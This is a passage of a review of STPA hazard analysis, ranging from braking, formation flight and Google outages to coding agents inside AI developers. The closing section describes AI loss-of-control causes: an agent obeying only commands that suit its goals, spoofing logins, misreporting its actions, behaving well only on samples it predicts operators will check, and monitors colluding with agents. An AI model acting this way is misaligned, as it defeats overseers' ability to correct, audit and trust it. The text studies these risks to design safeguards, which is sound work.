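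STPA can define what counts as a failure in such a search. If the program looks for gaps shorter than the stopping distance, it will also find dangerous runs in which the truck happened to drive on. But the ranking depends on the probabilities, which will be wrong if sensor errors tend to occur together, as in the earlier fog example.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models to invent tests. They argue that searches based on reinforcement learning need millions of training runs and lack the general knowledge of language models. They test a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model proposes room layouts, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more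 than 24 times, or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise it requests something new.

The team used a single laptop to compare 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, running the robot 50 times in each layout, or 25,600 times for each method. The robot succeeded in about 80 to 82 percent of runs on the random layouts. On the generated ones, it succeeded less often and collided more often. In one generated layout, with obstacles packed around the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 runs.

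The comparison favours the language models because they usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random layouts had as few as one of each. Comparing them with random layouts that also use the maximum numbers would be a fairer test of whether the models found unusual arrangements or just crowded the rooms. Some generated layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, so failures in those layouts may lie outside the conditions the robot is meant to handle.

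The success rate is also a poor measure of safety. The robot's first safety requirement is zero collisions, but a run counts as a success if the robot reaches the last tile, even after hitting obstacles. The critic's revisions could also work against the purpose of the search. One revision of the crowded layout put fewer obstacles near the start to reduce crashes. Collisions fell to 89, while runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15.

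Hodge and colleagues see their method as a supplement to STPA, which produces many scenarios but few rare extremes. Combining the two makes sense if the hazards from STPA also set the pass criterion, so that the program searches for collisions and loss of separation as well as unfinished tasks.

### Overriding a learned controller

A learned controller may behave differently in an untested scenario, however testers choose the ones they run. Runtime assurance adds a simpler controller that engineers can check. It lets the learned controller's commands through while they are safe and changes them when they would take the system towards a hazardous state.

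*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner et al., 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter has to keep the two aircraft apart and the wingman inside its permitted airspace. A safety pilot on board the wingman can take over at any time.

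The filter has to act well before the aircraft reach their minimum separation. Suppose the minimum is 100 metres and the wingman can reduce its closing speed by 2 m/s every second. If d is the distance between the aircraft in metres and c is the closing speed in m/s, the remaining margin is:

h = d − 100 − c²/4

At 150 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, h is −50. The aircraft are still legally separated, but the wingman can no longer slow down in time, like the car that was too close to stop. The filter therefore has to keep h at or above zero.

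The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe solves this problem repeatedly during the flight:

u_act = arg min ‖u_des − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the network's command and u_act is the command the aircraft receives. The filter chooses the command closest to the network's that satisfies the constraint, and each safety limit has its own constraint. The function α(h) is zero when the margin h is zero and increases with h. If α(h) is 0.5h, a margin of 40 metres may shrink by up to 20 metres per second, a margin of 4 metres by up to 2, and a margin of zero not at all. The filter therefore restricts the network little when the aircraft is far from the lead aircraft, and more as it gets closer.

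Engineers can check this filter without understanding the network. But the mathematics assumes that the filter starts in a safe state, receives correct data and keeps working. The STPA examined those assumptions and led to requirements such as these:

- Before a test begins, the system must check that the wingman is far enough from the lead aircraft and the airspace boundary. If it starts too close, no command may be able to prevent a violation.
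- All the values in the lead aircraft's position report must come from the same moment, and the wingman must tolerate small delays.
- The filter's own manoeuvres must not injure the pilot or overload the aircraft.
- If the filter detects that it has failed, control must switch to the safety pilot.

The analysis also revealed a need for six more signals between the controllers, the crew and the data recorder. One tells the crew which source is controlling the aircraft.

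The filter enforces only some of the limits. Hobbs and colleagues also list "soft" constraints, such as avoiding the lead aircraft's jet wash, which is dangerous only if the aircraft stays in it for more than a moment. They use these constraints to train the network and require that the pilot know the filter does not enforce them. They leave open how often the filter may miss an unsafe command or interfere with a safe one.

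The most worrying gap is that a wrong but plausible position report could go undetected. The network, the filter and a separate monitor of the aircraft's flight limits all receive the same reports. If a report puts the lead aircraft 50 metres too far away, the filter will calculate a command that is safe for the reported distance, not the real one, and will detect no fault in itself. Hobbs and colleagues require both aircraft to check the reports for unreasonable values, but a plausible error would pass. In the flight test, the safety pilot should be able to see the lead aircraft directly. An uncrewed version would lose that independent check, so its designers would need to replace it, perhaps with a radar on the wingman.

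Hobbs and colleagues analysed the design before anyone had flown it, so their work provides requirements for the filter but no evidence yet that the filter meets them.

### Where the analysis enters a safety case

A safety case connects requirements and evidence in one argument that a reviewer can challenge. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work for an autonomous system into eight stages. This University of York guidance covers the whole system down to its subsystems, while the university's AMLAS procedure covers learned components.

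STPA fits most naturally into the second stage, where analysts identify hazardous scenarios. For each decision, they compare the real situation with the system's internal model of it and consider every available option. For example, an object might be in a robot's path but missing from its internal model, and the robot might continue at the same speed. Hawkins and colleagues record the task, the real situation and the decision as the hazardous scenario. They leave out the error in the robot's internal model because it is only a possible cause.

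STPA likewise describes unsafe control actions without referring to false beliefs, so a team can use those descriptions in the second stage of SACE with little rewriting. The team can then use STPA's safety constraints in the third stage, which sets requirements for the system's behaviour, and STPA's component requirements in the fourth.

The sixth stage is to identify how the chosen design could fail. Hawkins and colleagues suggest HAZOP while the design is still abstract, and FMEA, perhaps with fault trees, once engineers have chosen the components. They do not assume any particular safety process, so engineers can use loss scenarios here too.

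The resulting argument has to support the claims that the design deals with every hazardous scenario on the list and that the list is good enough. Tests, proofs and design reviews can support the first claim. An STPA record helps support the second because a reviewer can see which commands and contexts the analysts considered, but it cannot prove that they missed nothing. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to validate the list, for instance by independent review or further simulation.

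For traceability, they also require the team to explain why meeting a component requirement is sufficient to meet the system requirement, not just link the two. In the braking example, the explanation is a short calculation showing that 0.10 seconds at 20 m/s uses 2 metres of a 2.7-metre margin. No such calculation supports a requirement to recognise people in any posture.

The guidance on runtime monitors seems too permissive. It calls for monitors to be independent of the components they check but allows them to use the same inputs. This is dangerous because, as the formation flight shows, separate software does not help when every computer receives the same wrong distance.

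SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", which is hard to settle for cars. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. SACE also does not cover the system once it enters service, so a company needs a separate process for acting on what its monitors record.

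### What standards and regulators require

The main standards require developers to look for hazards and show that they have dealt with them, but generally leave the choice of method open. According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, plan their verification, test the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. It presents STPA as one method they may use. ISO/PAS 8800 adds tests with synthetic edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model but, according to Hodge and colleagues, does not prescribe how to carry them out.

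SAE J3187, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International, explains how to apply STPA to safety-critical vehicle systems. Carmakers don't have to follow it unless a customer or regulator requires it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets developers choose how to build the evidence for it.

| Document | Main demand | Place of STPA |
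|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that arise without a fault | One possible method |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage the safety of AI components | Can supply the system-level analysis it relies on |
| SAE J3187 | None, as it is guidance | The subject of the document |
| UL 4600 | A safety case | One possible source of evidence |
| UN rules on automated driving | Safety management, a safety case, tests and monitoring | One possible source of evidence |

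The last row covers the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026 and which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle rules, lists as number 185.

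Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have audited safety processes covering the vehicle's whole life, carry out credible tests, and provide structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor vehicles in service, report on their performance, and equip them to store driving data. The proposal for the regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines simulation with tests on tracks and real roads.

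In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This suits automated driving, because a fixed list of tests would miss most of its failures. But manufacturers then have to justify many of their own tests and pass criteria, and a company could choose ones its car passes easily. An auditor who can trace each test back to a hazard is more likely to notice, for example, that a braking test used new tyres and a lightly loaded data network.

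## Does the method find what other hazard analyses miss?

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison with older methods such as fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the causes of accidents that the older methods found. It also found many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They write that STPA took much less time and money, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about.

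A blind test like that is the best kind, because analysts can't work backwards from an accident they have never heard of. But the handbook mentions these cases in only one sentence, without describing them. Comparisons that publish their counts are less favorable to STPA. It tends to produce more findings, but it also misses some that older methods produce, and in a controlled experiment it was the slowest method.

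### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven and had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

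The groups analysed software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time, so a strong group or an easy system should not have favoured any one method much.

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
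| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

With STPA, the groups listed about a third more safety requirements than with FMEA and nearly twice as many as with fault trees. STPA also took longer, so they listed only about 10 percent more requirements per minute than with FMEA. But they used almost all of the two hours with STPA and might have found more with extra time.

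Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all the requirements there are to find. Here it is the share of all the requirements the students listed. The three figures add up to exactly 100 percent, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or, more likely, duplicates were counted separately. In both cases, the column measures only the relative length of each list. It can't show whether STPA found the most important requirements, or even whether it found everything on the other two lists.

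The second column is more relevant to the question because it counts the different kinds of requirement, such as those about missing feedback. STPA's lead over FMEA is smaller in that column. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also based part of their classification on Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have helped STPA. Each group combined its members' work into one list, so the comparison uses only nine lists, three for each method.

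### Two analysts and one car

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) matched the two methods' results item by item for a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman, a doctoral student, applied STPA. Beer, a consultant with more than 20 years in industry, applied FMEA without seeing Sulaman's results.

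STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Many of these were narrow problems such as a missing signal, which Leveson and Thomas would call causes. The article's text puts the number that only STPA found at nine, but its table lists 11. The difference arises because two broad entries on the STPA list each match two on the FMEA list. Counting rows in the table gives:

| Found by | Entries |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
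| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| **Total** | **30** |

STPA identified needless automatic braking in connection with three different signals, but FMEA missed it. STPA missed failures in switching from automatic to manual braking and from manual to automatic. Beer gave both failures a priority score of 80 out of 125, well above most of the others.

That omission is a problem for STPA, because a handover between driver and computer is about who controls what. Of the 14 signals Sulaman analyzed, the closest to a handover was one that resets the system when the driver brakes. STPA's four categories help analysts examine the commands already in their diagram, but don't help them find commands that are missing from it.

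The results also suggest that older methods can find problems between components. STPA found five entries of this kind, and FMEA found three of them.

STPA had a clearer advantage in explaining causes. It listed late data as a possible cause of many of the hazards, similar to the late readings in the earlier braking example. FMEA often listed only "SW defect" or a failure of the communication software. An engineer can design a test for late data, but "SW defect" offers little guidance on what to test.

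Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce similar results and complement each other. But each method was applied by a single analyst, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from the methods rather than the analysts.

### Comparisons by the method's advocates

Slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) describe two early successes. An American missile defence system had already been through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months applying STPA to it. They found so many flaws that the programme delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything that the existing fault tree analysis had found, and more.

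Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a third comparison, on aircraft wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that a standard aviation safety process, which includes fault trees and FMEA, had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations.

Leveson co-wrote the spacecraft and wheel-brake studies, so critics can reasonably object that people who believe in a method will try harder with it and recognise its successes more readily. A method should be tested by people who know how to use it, but this applies to fault trees too, so a good comparison would give each method to its own experts. Sulaman and colleagues' study had the opposite imbalance, since the FMEA analyst had much more experience.

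The missile defence case has a different weakness. STPA was applied after the standard analyses, and a second analysis will usually find something new whatever the method. There was no comparison in which two other people spent three months repeating the standard analyses. The flaws STPA found were still serious enough to justify the delay, so the case is good evidence that STPA is worth adding to standard methods, but weaker evidence that it could replace them.

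Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared four methods for analysing automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause trouble. They evaluated the methods with a model of why people accept new technology. This is useful to a manager choosing a method, but it doesn't establish which one finds more hazards. The paper also discusses combining the four methods.

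The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared five hazard analysis methods for digital control systems, including STPA, FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP. Its research led to the conclusion that no single method was enough for nuclear plants. This conclusion is more modest than the handbook's claim and fits Sulaman and colleagues' results better. Sandia National Laboratories then helped develop HAZCADS, which combines STPA with fault trees.

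### Google's pilot

Google uses STPA to prevent outages in its software. In 2021 Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas reported on a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The engineers found defects, and catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) explains how such an incident can happen. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) Google limits the computing resources each internal service may use. A program monitors actual use and lowers the limit for any service that consistently needs less.

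In 2021 this program received far too low a figure for one important service, so it calculated a new limit below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could stop a mistaken reduction, but the system didn't notify anyone that a reduction was pending. The new limit took effect and caused a significant outage.

The program had followed its rule correctly, as Mars Polar Lander's software had. In STPA's terms, the control action "reduce the limit" was unsafe because the service still needed the resources, and the program's process model was wrong because its feedback was wrong. Engineers had paid much more attention to the rule than to the feedback. Falzone and Sloss have seen the same pattern in other systems, which suggests that STPA was useful partly because it made engineers examine the feedback.

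They write that the faulty calculation "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the program. This is little evidence for the method if they already knew how the outage had happened, because hindsight makes one scenario in a long list look obvious.

The judgement about the four incidents has a similar problem. It can show that STPA's categories cover each defect and that the information needed to find it existed beforehand. But engineers might have overlooked the warning among hundreds of others, or decided that it wasn't worth fixing. It also matters how many major incidents the analysis would not have prevented, because preventing four out of five would be far more impressive than preventing four out of 50. And no other team spent five months analysing the same systems with FMEA, so we can't tell whether FMEA would have found the same defects.

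Later results avoid the problem of hindsight. According to Falzone and Sloss, each analysis of a complex system takes a few engineer-weeks, and together the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. Google fixed some quickly and planned larger changes for others. Nobody knows how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage, so the number of incidents prevented is also unknown.

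Google has kept using STPA. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes work on dozens of the company's internal systems. Engineers who have to justify their time would probably have dropped a method that found nothing useful. Their continued use shows that they find STPA worthwhile, but they could have had good results with another method.

### Ranking without probabilities

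STPA doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, so a team with hundreds of loss scenarios has little guidance on where to start. FMEA does rank them. In Sulaman and colleagues' version, the analyst scores severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three:

priority = severity × probability × detectability

For example, a severity of 5 with 4 for each of the others gives the score of 80 for the braking handover.

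Leveson replies that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a software design error. The scores in this study give her some support. A probability of 0.01 percent scores 1 and a probability of 50 percent scores 5, so a problem that is 5,000 times as likely gets a priority only five times as high. The detectability scale, as the article describes it, is also reversed. A cause that existing checks would almost certainly catch scores 5, which raises its priority instead of lowering it.

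Analysts still need a good way to rank hazards. Sulaman graded the STPA hazards by severity, which needs no probabilities, but rated 16 of the 22 as catastrophic, which would leave a manager with 16 top priorities. It seems better to use STPA to find the problems and to estimate frequencies separately where there is data, for example for worn brakes or sensor faults. HAZCADS also looks promising, because its fault trees can show which unsafe commands are enough on their own to cause serious harm.

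### Different analysts, different lists

Two competent people can analyse the same system and get different results. Sulaman and colleagues accept that judgement affects every stage of a hazard analysis. It even affected how they matched their two lists, since Beer found a match that Sulaman had missed.

In their quarry analysis, Baumgart and Punnekkat judged that a late request for remote control of a hauler could frustrate the operator but not create a hazard. That is true if she wants to take the hauler to a workshop. But if she wants to steer it away from a person and there is no separate emergency stop, a late request could be fatal. Another analyst might have thought of that context and added an entry for it.

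Defenders of STPA can reply that this happens with every method, and that STPA at least leaves a record. A reviewer can find the entry for a late request, see which context the analysts considered and suggest another. Thomas's tables make such gaps easier to spot. But neither reply shows how much STPA results vary in practice. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same system to several teams per method. Sulaman and colleagues propose a study of this kind, with teams of three or four.

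### What does everyone miss?

In slides for a conference of the computing association USENIX (2025), Google staff described STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". The missing handover shows that this claim is too strong.

Sulaman and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how many hazards neither method found. FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. It also found eight that STPA missed. If those eight were also half of what STPA missed, another eight would remain unfound, for a total of about 38. By this estimate, STPA found 58 percent of the hazards, FMEA found 50 percent, and the two together found 79 percent.

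Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the estimate is probably too low, because some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The numbers are also small, so the estimate could easily be off by several hazards.

No hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards, so incompleteness is a weak reason to prefer FMEA or fault trees to a systems-theoretic analysis. Because any one method may miss hazards, it is better to use two, preferably with two analysts who don't see each other's work until the end. If their lists barely overlap, there are probably many hazards that neither analyst found.

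### Cost and scale

The published times for an STPA vary widely, mainly because the systems analysed differ so much. A group of seven students finished an STPA exercise in about two hours, while the missile defence analysis took two people three months. The students also found fault trees and FMEA tables easier to draw than STPA's diagrams and tables. These results don't support the claim that STPA generally takes less effort than other methods, though avoiding a major outage is well worth a few engineer-weeks.

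*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands, which could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Each command in this example adds 16 scenarios, so doubling the commands about doubles the work, though the paper warns of exponential growth. The work can still be too much for a small team.

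The number of possible contexts grows exponentially, as Thomas's tables showed. Harel (2026) rightly argues in *STPD* that this makes an exhaustive analysis infeasible. Analysts can instead start with a few serious losses and use broad variables, as Thomas does, though a broad category may hide a dangerous combination.

For systems that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as smart-home devices, Harel suggests a "lean" version of STPA that focuses on changes of state, timing and conflicting assumptions. Google has also adapted what it calls pure STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, according to its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. This suggests that the full method was too slow even for a company with many engineers.

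### Systems made of other systems

Baumgart and Punnekkat's complaint that STPA examines one command at a time matters most when several independent machines work together. They worry particularly that the machines could have conflicting information about the situation, or could deadlock, with messages that look correct leaving every machine waiting.

Suppose the fleet software releases a hauler only after the operator's remote control confirms that it is ready, and the remote control confirms only after the fleet software has released the hauler. Nobody can move the hauler, even though neither system has sent a dangerous command. An analyst using ordinary STPA could find this deadlock by asking why the release command might be missing when it is needed, but she would have to think of the deadlock herself. A program can find it automatically by searching a Petri net, the kind of diagram Baumgart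 and Punnekkat propose.

Harel's example of disagreement is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. After someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held a target's position, the unit restarted in a different mode and supplied its own position instead of the target's.

Harel uses the accident to argue for checking that all parts of a running system agree on what they are doing. Such a check would probably have helped, but ordinary STPA can also describe the accident. Sending coordinates is unsafe when they are the sender's own, and the sender's process model was wrong because the unit had changed mode. The earlier braking analysis found a similar disagreement between the AEB and speed controllers.

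The criticism is therefore strongest for long sequences of messages among many machines, where people are bad at working through the possibilities. For two or three controllers, an analyst who applies ordinary STPA carefully should find many of the same problems.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can make the analysis much faster and cheaper. Hong and colleagues generated their 1,159 hazards for the hiking chatbot in a few minutes for less than $2. Reading the list would now take most of the time, more than 19 hours at one minute per hazard. They did not measure how many of the hazards were correct.

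*LLM-Integrated Framework* measured this in March 2025. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the handbook's control structure for an aircraft's brakes, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the results.

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
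| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result in the second row is inflated. The hazards in the prompt came from several of the handbook's examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards that didn't belong to the aircraft, such as a communication error that prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, the number of useful scenarios falls from 49 to 27, or 54 percent of the 50. Some of the remaining scenarios also have little to do with brakes, such as a structural failure of the wing.

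The score for unsafe control actions is more believable. It is also better than the results of two earlier studies cited in the same paper, in which about half of the output, or less, was correct. But the brake example is public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on the handbook's answers. The developers also did not count the unsafe control actions and scenarios that GPT-4o missed.

GPT-4o did better at checking links between hazards and losses. Across 75 possible pairs from five handbook examples, it found every link the handbook lists and suggested several more. At least one of the extra links was right. The handbook's radiation therapy example lists unnecessary radiation to a non-patient as a hazard but doesn't link it to physical injury. GPT-4o is a useful reviewer because it caught this omission by the method's own developers, even if people have to reject some of its other suggestions.

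In *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (October 2025), Martins, da Silva and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to extract losses, hazards and safety constraints from documents that describe how a planned system will operate. The model missed 19 percent of the items in the reference answers, and about 80 percent of what it extracted was correct.

Of their 134 documents, 99 were AI-generated, so the model may do worse on documents that engineers write. The reference answers may also have gaps. Martins and colleagues built a second tool that identified incorrect extracted sentences with 89 percent accuracy. This helps catch wrong entries, but the tool can't detect hazards that nobody wrote down.

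Both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so a team today could probably get much better results. Human review is still necessary, but it is difficult. An engineer can quickly spot an irrelevant item, such as a satellite in an analysis of aircraft brakes, but after reading 50 plausible scenarios she may not notice that the most dangerous one is missing.

She could reduce this risk by writing her own list before looking at the model's, then using the overlap to estimate what both had missed. Researchers could also give a model the design of a system that had an accident after the model's training ended. Waymo's collision after a car lost sight of an officer directing traffic would be a good case. This would be the kind of blind test that Leveson and Thomas mention, because the model could not have learned the answer from news reports. Researchers could then publish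 every scenario the model missed.

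## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI?

A car's pedestrian detector performs one task, and its designers can describe the roads where it will be used. A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and send email, and its developer cannot list everything people will use it for. Analysts who apply STPA to such a model have to define the system before they can identify its hazardous states.

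Dobbe argued in 2022 that analysing the model alone is too narrow. For example, developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness, but the discrimination continues if police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Developers may then train the next version on those arrest records. Dobbe would include both the source of the data and the officers' use of the predictions in the system being analysed.

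More recent work examines how people could lose control of an AI system. This has already happened, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which refers to "loss-of-control incidents of the past six months".

### From the vehicle to the developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI company that lets its own model write and run code on its internal systems. They treated the whole company as the system, so its staff count as controllers, as in PHASE. The table compares their analysis with the earlier braking example.

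| | Emergency braking | Coding agent inside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | The car | The company's code, and the agent that changes it |
| Controllers | Driver, AEB and speed controllers | Safety and security staff, software engineers, the agent |
| Commands | Brake, release throttle | Stop the agent, change its permissions, replace its output |
| Feedback | Distance and speed | Activity logs, alerts, the agent's replies |
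| Example of a hazard | Car too close to stop | Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities |

The agent appears twice because engineers control the agent and the agent controls the code.

Carlucci and colleagues name six losses, all from the developer's point of view: intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over internal systems. They leave out deaths and damage to other companies because they treat these as losses for society, a higher-level system. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

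The six-loss scheme seems too narrow. A carmaker counts dead pedestrians as a loss even though pedestrians are not part of the car. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts how news broke in July 2026 that OpenAI was responsible for a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Under the six-loss scheme, an agent's break-in at another company counts only for its effects on the agent's own developer, such as reputational or legal harm.

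### Loss of control as a weakening control loop

People use "loss of control" for different events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that ignored every stop command for an hour and then obeyed would probably meet the European definition but not the report's.

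STAMP already treats every safety problem as a loss of control in some sense. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing each case by the part of the control loop that has weakened. It also lists AI-related causes that analysts can use as prompts in STPA's fourth step. The table paraphrases some of these causes.

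| Part of the loop | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Controller's decisions | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or relax a safety rule because no accident has happened yet |
| Controller's process model | The AI learned a different goal from the one its developers intended, or is more capable than their tests showed |
| Controlled process | The AI obeys only the commands that suit its goals |
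| Commands on their way to the AI | The AI manipulates the login system so that a real operator looks like an impostor |
| Feedback | The AI gives inaccurate information about what it has done |

These prompts can remind analysts of causes they would otherwise miss. An engineer used to brakes and sensors might not consider that people could be unwilling to turn off a profitable system. But the list contains only the causes Barrett and colleagues thought of, and they call it preliminary.

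Several weaknesses can build up without an accident until some event exposes them all at once. For example, a company might come to rely on an agent, cut back the checks on its work, and then install a more capable version. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits and a safety review of every significant change. They do not say how weak a loop must become before control is lost, which is the same problem as deciding when a corroding tank becomes hazardous.

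Carlucci and colleagues come closer to a threshold. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. In simplified form, control is lost when:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act > time until harm

Suppose an automated process will release a harmful code change to customers in 60 minutes. An alert takes 30 minutes to reach a person, the decision takes 20 minutes, and undoing the change takes 15. The total is 65 minutes, so the company has lost control of that change even if everyone does their job. If a manager could decide in 10 minutes, the total would fall to 55 and the company would have control again.

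On this definition, loss of control is a hazardous state, like a car being too close to an obstacle to stop in time. It may cause no harm, for example if the customers' own checks catch the change. But Carlucci and colleagues also list loss of human control as one of their six losses, and Barrett and colleagues cite a writer who treats it as a harm in itself. Analysts can use either meaning but have to choose one. If they treat loss of control as a loss, they need to identify a hazard that comes before it, such as an alert system that is too slow for the agent it monitors.

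### A surveillance agent

Barrett and colleagues tried their prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Human operators check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent or change the terms it looks for. The hazard is a bombing threat that nobody has identified.

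In one scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict bombings better than the operators' list of terms, so it stops relying on the list. When the operators notice that it hasn't flagged some chats containing listed terms, they correct it, which makes it miss more threats. The operators' process model is wrong because they assume that disobedience means worse performance.

In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the operators will sample and behaves well only on those. If operators checked 300 randomly chosen chats about real bomb plots and found that the agent had flagged them all, they could normally use the 3/n rule to estimate that it misses at most about 1 percent of such chats. But if the agent knew which chats they would check, they could not infer anything about the others, even from a sample of 3,000.

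The scenario suggests some requirements. The operators could choose the sample after the agent has made its decisions, and store the original chats where the agent cannot alter them. They could also rely more on information from other sources that the agent cannot influence.

The example lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. It gives little attention to false alarms, although a person the agent wrongly flags could be investigated or arrested. Barrett and colleagues found the prompts straightforward to apply, but this is weak evidence because they wrote both the prompts and the example. A better test would be to have two groups of analysts assess the same system, with only one group using the prompts.

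They acknowledge that they consider only people controlling a process that contains AI, and only while it is in operation. They exclude groups of interacting agents, AI systems that modify their own training, and systems with no single controller. They also leave open whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a system, the analysis might at least show designers that they should not build it.

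Their prompts do not cover AI controllers, but according to Carlucci and colleagues, developers already use AI models to monitor coding agents because people cannot read all the logs. An analyst would have to extend the prompts to cover a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the agent or colludes with it.

### Responsibilities without a name

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two companion methods. With one of them, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts examine a plan before engineers have a detailed design. They start from a concept of operations, a document that describes who will run a system, what they may do and what information they will receive. They then check whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

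AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company, using developers' safety frameworks and risk reports and Californian and European law. From this they built a model with 21 control relationships and found about 50 completeness and consistency items. One is whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act.

The public documents describe technical safeguards in some detail but say much less about who decides policy. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

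- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting the model, or moving its work elsewhere, if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Californian law requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to find out who is responsible for them.

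Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents, so their findings are about what an outsider can verify. They accept that somebody inside each company may hold all four responsibilities. Combining several developers' documents can also hide gaps, because a safeguard that only one developer describes still appears in the generic company.

They report another imbalance, in which a named executive can expand a model's deployment before a full audit but nobody has matching authority to reduce it. Their own table partly contradicts this, since it lists the same executive as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The actual, narrower gap seems to be that the documents name nobody who can pause a model already in use when staff begin to doubt it.

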